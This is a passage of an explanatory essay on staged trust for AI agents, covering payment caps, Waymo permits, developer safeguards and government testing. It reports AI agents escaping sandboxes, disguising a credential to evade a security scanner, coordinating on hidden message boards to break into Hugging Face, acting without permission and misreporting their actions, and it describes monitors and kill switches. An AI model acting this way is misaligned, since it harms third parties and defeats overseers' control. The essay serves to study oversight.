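The last step matters when an action has to wait. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and the version becomes 42. A program that relied on the earlier approval would still send the order to the market. The enforcement point refuses it, and the agent has to seek approval again under version 42.

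The paper's actual test used a simulated broker and lower version numbers. The agent started with a ceiling of $30,000 an order and a current limit of $10,000. When market conditions became unlike those in its evaluation, the evidence from that evaluation stayed valid but no longer applied. The agent lost permission to trade live and could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. It regained its authority when conditions returned to normal. In a related test, the software refused an order approved under version 1 after the version had changed to 2, and the order never reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.

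With a more risk-tolerant policy, the same loss of evidence left the agent with a $5,000 limit and permission to trade live. How much authority an agent gets therefore depends on both the evidence and how much risk someone decides to accept.

These tests cover one simulated domain. The agent's authority shrank and recovered, but the paper doesn't test gradually widening authority from a low starting point, which is the half of staged trust that companies want most. In the tests, the software checked orders before they reached the broker, but if a real bank accepts a payment just before the version changes, the change can't reverse the payment. The software can respond only to changes it detects and has been set up to treat as relevant. If nobody recorded that the trial used only English invoices, buying the Brazilian firm wouldn't affect the agent's authority.

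### Why evidence shouldn't raise the ceiling

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a reason for fixing the ceiling separately. Whoever benefits from an agent's authority may be able to manufacture evidence of its competence. If good results automatically raised the ceiling, a dishonest supplier could send a hundred easy invoices to build up the agent's clean record before sending a forgery.

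The paper proposes setting a maximum on an agent's authority at the time of the grant and letting later evidence change that authority only within the maximum. Suppose a company's software raises an agent's payment cap from $300 to $2,000 and then to $40,000 after set numbers of clean payments. For security purposes, the company has granted $40,000 from the start, because anyone who can produce the right record can reach that cap. Lowering the cap after a quiet period doesn't solve the problem, since the same behaviour can raise it again.

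So the software could safely raise and lower the procurement agent's cap below $2,000, provided the company is prepared for misuse of a $2,000 cap. The finance director would have to make a new decision, with a new safety case, to raise the cap above $2,000.

### Permits for driverless cars

California applies staged trust to driverless cars. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy commercially (Mishra, 2026, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*). Under the rules adopted in April 2026, makers of light-duty vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. The law firm Covington (2026) says the rules also tighten safety case, reporting and enforcement requirements for all manufacturers.

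The mileage threshold is low. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than about once in 17,000 miles. A typical American drives 17,000 miles in little more than a year, and most go much longer without a serious crash. The test miles can reveal a bad system, but a manufacturer needs other evidence to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers.

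According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test self-driving cars with a driver, and only six have received permits to test without one. Cruise reached the final stage, deployment, but later lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had its authority both widened and narrowed. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo could operate mainly around San Francisco, San Jose and Los Angeles until California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the permitted area on 21 November 2025. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo then asked a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area, which included San Diego and Sacramento. The CPUC (2026) approved the plan on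 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

On 11 November that year, the DMV amended Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day.

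The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) says Waymo's cars may still use ordinary streets. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and driving more miles without a crash wouldn't be enough.

Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling when this happened, according to the newspaper's analysis, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But the DMV was concerned about a particular kind of failure that put construction workers at risk, and a good average doesn't rule that out. Total crashes would have been a poor guide too, because Waymo runs far more driverless cars in California than anyone else. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-vehicle crashes recorded in the state that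 year.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides once, in May, because of construction zones, but the problem returned after it resumed them. The DMV said that earlier corrective measures hadn't worked. This time the DMV, rather than Waymo, will decide when the evidence is good enough.

Medicine has similar proposals with less definite thresholds. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that a system first flag possible problems, then recommend responses for a clinician to review, and finally take part directly in a few defined tasks. The system would need "confirmed reliability" to reach the second stage and "convincing evidence" of safe and stable behaviour to reach the third. Two hospitals could interpret those conditions very differently, whereas California's 50,000-mile threshold may be too low but is easy to check.

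### A new model with an old record

Suppose the vendor replaces the model after the procurement agent has completed its 1,200 clean trials. The trials tested the old model, so they don't by themselves justify letting the agent keep its $2,000 cap, even though the product has the same name and login. In one of ACCA's tests, replacing the trading agent's model removed support for a claim about the model, and the agent's authority shrank.

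The bank refuses payments above $2,000 regardless of the model, so that part of the safety case still holds. But the company needs to test again whether the agent can get around its limits.

The company can also reuse the old invoices to test the new model, since the old model's results don't carry over. Staff already know the right answers, so the new model could process all 1,200 in a test environment within hours instead of five weeks. If the company keeps adjusting the agent until it passes, however, the agent may fit those particular invoices too closely, and the company will need new ones. Meanwhile, a $300 cap needs only 180 clean trials, which live invoices would supply in less than a week.

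Agents that learn are harder to deal with because they can change without any update from the vendor. An agent that saves notes about suppliers and consults them later changes a little every day. It could never build a record if the company treated it as a new agent after every note, but ignoring the notes would let one planted by a forger influence later payments. ACCA would re-examine authority only when a change affects evidence or conditions relevant to that authority. The company could apply the same idea by letting the agent record a supplier's usual invoice layout but never its bank details, and by repeating the test regularly with the current notes.

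### Small payments and large ones

A clean record on small invoices doesn't show that an agent can be trusted with large ones. An agent that has paid 24,000 small invoices without an error appears to meet the standard for uncapped payments, where the break-even error rate was 1 in 8,000. But a $40,000 building invoice may involve staged payments, disputed work and contract changes, which don't arise when the company buys paper. Larger invoices also attract more determined forgers. In ACCA's terms, the record is valid but doesn't apply. The paper makes a similar point about trading, where success with practice money doesn't show how an agent will perform when its own orders move the market.

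The company could run a separate trial on large invoices, but it may not have enough of them. If it receives 20 a month, collecting 24,000 would take 100 years, so no realistic record can justify letting the agent pay them alone. The company also has little reason to allow this, because a person could review all 20 in under three and a half hours a month, even at ten minutes each.

### Good behaviour until the stakes rise

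An agent's record can mislead if its conduct depends on how much is at stake, just as a borrower who plans to disappear with a large loan may first repay several small ones. A model that recognises tests might behave well in them, and even if a model doesn't do this, an attacker can wait for the cap to rise before targeting it. More payments without incident at $300 wouldn't reveal either problem.

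The company can limit how much it loses if the agent fails after gaining more authority. Suppose the agent saves $5 on each of 1,000 invoices a month, or $5,000 a month, but makes only bad payments on its first day with a $2,000 payment cap. The bank's daily limit of $20,000 would hold the loss to four months of savings. With a daily limit of $5,000 for the first few weeks, the same failure would cost one month's savings. Smaller steps reduce the loss from a failure, but they don't show that the agent would behave well at the next step.

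If the agent fails, another run of clean payments shouldn't be enough to restore its authority, because it also had a clean run before the failure. The company needs to find the cause and test the correction, as the DMV requires of Waymo.

### Authority that only goes up

Commercial pressure mostly favors widening an agent's authority. A higher cap produces visible savings every month, while a lower one prevents losses that might never have happened. After a year, the staff who used to pay invoices may have left or changed jobs, leaving nobody to do the work if a manager wants to reduce the agent's authority. Research on staged autonomy can share this bias. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of increasing autonomy and includes the ability to roll back among its safeguards, but it gives much more space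 to how an agent moves up a stage.

ExxonMobil's two systems, as its employees describe them, show that a company can choose to give an agent less authority than it can technically handle. Zheng and colleagues say an organisation can return a system to a lower level of authority without reassessing its capability, which removes one reason for delay. The ACCA paper suggests making demotion faster than promotion, with a waiting period so that authority doesn't swing back and forth.

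Making withdrawal the default also helps. The procurement agent's safety case expires on 31 August, so its authority ends unless somebody renews the case. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the savings should decide whether to renew it. The company can check that withdrawal is still possible by having staff pay the invoices themselves one day a month. At about 48 invoices a day, this would cost about $240 in lost savings each time.

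## How AI developers restrict their own models

A developer lets a model act on its own computers before another company can buy that model to run a procurement agent. Much of a model's training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If a task involves running code, the model usually runs it in a sandbox. Testers then set harder tasks, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off to see what the model can do. Next, the developer deploys the model internally, and staff use it for their own work, with real access, whether or not it is later released.

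Before a model's public release, OpenAI's employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November 2026 safety policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*. That is far more authority than a procurement agent with a $2,000 cap has. A check just before public release therefore comes after the model may already have had this access, and a model that the developer never means to release might not be checked at all.

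### What triggers a safeguard

OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework. Under the version described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each.

| Threshold | What the model could do | When OpenAI needs safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Before deployment |
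| Critical | Open up new routes to severe harm, without precedent | During development as well |

A group of OpenAI's safety staff reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A model rated High can't be released until its safeguards are good enough, and work on a model rated Critical shouldn't go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Both thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how it behaves. In 2025, OpenAI put "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards" on a separate list of research topics because they didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. Most of the problems in 2026 involved topics on that list. OpenAI wrote a governance framework in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, but the framework's risk process applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

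Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports.

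The reason was competition. If a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one sets the pace, and the world may be no safer. That argument is serious, but a promise that lapses when rivals are close doesn't bind the developer when it is most tempted to cut corners. Publishing a risk report is useful because it lets outsiders criticise a decision to continue, but it doesn't restrain the developer as a stopping rule could. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

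### A model withdrawn from internal use

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company withdrew a model from its own staff that year. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It often kept trying to get past barriers in its sandbox, whereas earlier models gave up.

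In one case, OpenAI staff told a model to post its results in a public programming contest only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission. The harm was slight but irreversible, because other participants had already seen the submission and six later record-setting entries cite it.

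In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential so that the scanner would miss it, and openly told the user that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of actions could lead somewhere that no one would have approved, even if each step looked acceptable. It paused access and then took these steps:

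1. Staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests.
2. They trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, which it had been bad at.
3. They added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
4. They gave users a better view of what the model had done.
5. They replayed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards.
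6. They restored limited access, with monitoring.

In the replays, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, which is a weak reason to rate its severity as low.

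This is fully staged trust, including the half that companies tend to neglect. OpenAI looked for the cause and tested the correction before restoring any access. The evidence for restoring access is harder to judge. The replays used known failures, so they provide little evidence about new ones. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but without the number of sessions, nobody can calculate what failure rate that rules out.

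### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover all of its tests. On the day it published that account, OpenAI was linking the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next incident didn't know how significant this was.
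- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared service, the security team opened an incident. It removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed.
- On 8 July, agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.
- From 11 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for other systems.
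- By 19 July, they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier.

METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident independently with Redwood Research, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

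The model behind most of this was an internal research prototype that was never going to be considered for release. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI did not place any model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until GPT-6 Astra in September. So neither threshold in the framework seems to have called for safeguards around the prototype while OpenAI was testing it.

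OpenAI restricted its models more tightly for customers than for its own testers. The evaluation lacked the standing instructions, reviewing model and safety classifiers used in the company's public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both findings after the event, when it knew what to look for, but even a much smaller effect would have been useful.

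The task made things worse because an agent stuck on an impossible problem had no accepted way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

Some agents recognised that they were attacking a real company and refused to take part. Their refusal gave little protection, because the agents that carried on could share whatever they found. If only 1 agent in 100 were willing to start such an attack, a group of 1,200 would include about 12. Other agents hesitated and then went ahead. One had noted that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation. GPT-6 Astra made a very similar mistake in the AI Security Institute's simulations, where it treated an automatic reply as authorisation.

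OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

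### Other break-ins during testing

Anthropic had similar problems to OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave models internet access.

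More cases came to light as OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity. In September, it disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An experimental model had also accessed an Australian health system database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents varied widely and some may have been trivial, but the total makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as a one-off.

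### The September halt

On 20 September, during a training run, an agent that OpenAI meant to work offline used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. Its access was limited, and the monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents had come eleven days after they regained internet access.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's rule from August gave staff 30 minutes to respond to the most severe alerts. Either this alert didn't count as most severe, or staff took several times longer than the rule allowed.

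OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. Taking away a model's tools removes almost all of its direct authority, which makes this a sensible fallback for a developer that doesn't yet know what went wrong. It also seriously hinders research with these models, which depends heavily on letting them run code.

During an eleven-day pause in training its frontier models, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October, with the models cut off from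 the internet.

OpenAI relied mainly on its own evidence when it decided to resume training. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its internal systems in a pilot and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. Unlike Waymo, which needs its regulator's agreement to return to freeways, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training.

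### A central switch, and safety cases for training

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for stopping its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes how it works. Every research task has its own identifier. Before a model produces output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if a person or a monitoring model has stopped the task. If Control Room fails, the models it covers can't run until it recovers. At the time of the report, this last rule applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

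Output stops at most 35 seconds after a person or a monitor decides to stop the task, whether or not the model cooperates. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to reach that decision, so a quicker switch in September would have saved most of the two and a half hours only if someone had been ready to use it.

In September, OpenAI also proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue, and by November it was putting this into practice. It now wants stronger evidence of a model's alignment throughout training and accepts that this may slow releases. It requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent.

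A safety case for training is harder to write than the one for paying invoices because training is supposed to change the model. OpenAI's review of a run that contributed to the July prototype found that the agents increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated with each other without authorisation as training went on. The training had rewarded some of the probing. A safety case approved on the first day would no longer have described the model a few weeks later. The case therefore needs conditions that end it early, such as the monitor detecting unauthorised communication more often than a set limit. It would also have had to cover the package service, which nobody had thought of as a way to communicate before the agents turned it into a message board.

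The offshore industry also differs in that a regulator has to accept the operator's safety case, whereas here the developer that wants the run to continue also approves the case for continuing it.

### The shelved release

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The September incident involved a different model.

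Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less likely to give up on difficult work, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A company using a procurement agent would face the same trade-off. An agent that stops whenever an order is missing leaves work for the staff, but one that never stops might alter the order to match the invoice. If it also misreports what it did, the company may not find out.

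OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was based on the model's conduct, unlike the decisions that the Preparedness Framework's thresholds require. GPT-6 Astra crossed the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with safeguards. Conduct seems a better reason than capability to withhold authority from an agent, since a customer can set limits on a very capable model that stays within them.

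OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only seven weeks after the announcement. Jain had said that the shelved model "didn't quite meet the bar", and called the bar extremely high. Customers cannot tell from that description whether the next model met the same bar or a lower one. Shelving a release also does not by itself stop the developer's own staff from using the model, and they may have the broadest access of anyone.

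### Releasing a model to selected users

Developers can also give some users capabilities that others don't get, as Anthropic has done with Claude Mythos. The generally available version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI said in September that it would use a programme called Daybreak to widen access and loosen those safeguards.

The case for restricted release is strong in cybersecurity because a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may use the same words to ask a model where the hospital's network is weak. The model can't reliably distinguish between them from the text, but the developer can find out who its customers are and what they do.

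But restricting who may use a model does not restrict what the model can do. If a company lets only its finance director start the procurement agent, the agent can still pay the wrong account. The bank's $2,000 cap limits the agent no matter who starts it. Restricted release limits only who has access, so it protects against people who would misuse a model but does little about a model that goes beyond its instructions. In July, for example, the only people using OpenAI's prototype were the company's own researchers.

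Restricted release can even increase what a model can do, because selected users receive a version that refuses less, and they often want to connect it to important systems. They need good sandboxes and narrow credentials more than ordinary customers do. A developer could make these safeguards a condition of access, which would limit what the model can do as well as who can use it.

### Restraint under commercial pressure

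Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The company said that one such measure, securing its research environments, had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, it also committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard.

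Sceptics in an online discussion, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, pointed out that the August pause covered only some training and lasted two weeks. A more serious criticism is that OpenAI's biggest pauses came after something had gone wrong. It did not pause after the warning signs in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several more. Pausing is easiest to justify to colleagues and investors after the press has reported an incident. The two exceptions, the long-horizon model and GPT-6.1 Astra, show that a developer can act on its own test results, at least when the delay is only weeks.

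On 30 November, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the announcement as the second part of his September call for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to protect its models better against theft.

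Amodei described the training delay as proactive and said no particular safety risk had prompted it, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to one. The delay does show that a company may do more than its policy requires. The opposite could happen under different leaders or in a closer race, and Anthropic's customers couldn't hold it to a promise it no longer makes.

Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped on news of the delay. Investors may have thought a disaster would cost the company more than a six-week delay. But a single day's price is weak evidence, and investors might react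 differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

Commercial pressure also affects which restrictions a developer chooses. A model that stays inside the company earns nothing from customers, but it can still help build the next model. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control, and that the options under discussion included keeping future models in-house or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Keeping models in-house would slow a developer's research much less than stopping training, but it would leave the models where they have the broadest access. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate the risk.

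Under one of its new measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. This gives staff time to run tests, but OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble more than six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and the time didn't help because the warning didn't reach the right people. Amodei also wants governments to require testing by government agencies or other outsiders, and risk assessments that cover models in internal use. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, such rules would also bind its competitors.

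## Government testing and independent audit of models

Rules that bind every developer need somebody outside the companies to apply them. Such a body might have any of four powers:

- to see, by obtaining documents, incident reports or records of what a model did;
- to test, by running the model under conditions it chooses;
- to publish its findings without the developer's permission;
- to stop a release, or to have a model withdrawn afterwards.

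A body can have some of these powers without the others. A company's auditor sees its books and publishes an opinion on them, but can't stop the company from trading. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was in a similar position in September 2026. It had found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulation, but OpenAI could still release the model, and did so with its safeguards switched on.

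### The US executive order of June 2026

President Donald Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
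2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that description.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline at every step, and the government can't use the order to block a release. Congress could still create a mandatory licence for new models, but under section 3(c) nothing in this part of the order authorises one.

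A law firm's commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That is plausible, but informal pressure is a poor substitute for a rule because developers can't tell how much cooperation is enough, and officials can apply the pressure for reasons unrelated to safety.

According to the same commentary, the 30-day period replaced a proposed 90-day review. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, so 30 days is long enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones for a surprising model.

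The order is also narrow. A model wouldn't be "covered" just because it habitually acts without permission, though that behavior was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The review also wouldn't have applied to the prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

### The American testing centre

The US Commerce Department already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials told the center to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order.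 The agreements let the center examine models before release, but it can't block a release.

The centre used to publish its assessments, but in June officials told it to stop while they put the order into effect. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into the White House. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre still wasn't publishing, had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

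Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Outsiders could check for this much more easily if the centre still published its results, because they could compare them with AISI's results on the same models.

The centre also lacks an agreed method for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a huge mistake made along the way. Such a test would pass a procurement agent that tried to open the payroll file and then paid the correct £312.

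### Britain's early access

AISI has more money and still publishes, but it has no legal right to access a model before release. The developer has to agree, and events in autumn 2026 showed that the developer's government could object too. The Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

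Without early access, AISI could still test a model once it was on sale and warn customers about any problems, but the developer would lose the chance to fix them before anyone had connected the model to a bank account.

The same article reports that Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This would give the US government more information, but it wouldn't let anyone stop a release.

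### European powers over general-purpose models

The European Union comes closest to having a power to stop. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them:

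1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If those don't settle the matter, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, lists source code, hosting infrastructure and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) among the things it can require.
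3. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission can't block a release, though it can remove the model from the European market afterward. This limit matters more when the developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloaded them still has a working copy after the model is withdrawn. A company that keeps the weights and hosts the model itself can withdraw it within hours.

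These powers concern models on the European market. A prototype that a developer only ever tests in California probably falls outside them.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state trusts companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. The evidence should also help lawmakers write better rules later.

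The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, which few other rules require. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official can block a release.

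Under SB 53, developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it leaves out many other incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from an Australian health department portal, and OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September. Because the direct harm was minor, SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report even if the portal had been Californian.

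New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill legislators first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that prohibition. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the frameworks in both states. These frameworks rely on disclosure and checking, so a developer doesn't need the state's permission to release a model.

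Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern private auditors. SB 813, as introduced, had the state approve private organisations to certify models, and gave developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The protection was an incentive to get certified, but developers could still release uncertified models, and the bill gave no power to block them. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it wouldn't create a power to block a release either.

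### Australia's proposed law

The breach of the health portal led Australia to propose stronger measures. Its government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for every "frontier AI" company that wants to operate there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties. Companies would have to secure their models through development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards.

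The government has not yet published a draft bill for these promises, and its announcement gave no start date or threshold for deciding which companies are covered. In July, before it added the frontier AI duties, the government expected to introduce its AI standards legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The announced duties don't include approval before release. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where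 the government would find people able to do the evaluations. That is a fair question for any country, given the American centre's small budget.

A parliamentary committee has since added some details. Its final report, as described in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), favours giving evaluators "employee-like access" inside AI companies. A company that trains its models abroad could satisfy the rule through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain mandatory incident reports to penalise the company that made them, although regulators could still investigate independently. That should encourage prompt reporting but weaken deterrence somewhat. The committee's proposed licences would apply to data centres, not models, and none of its recommendations is law.

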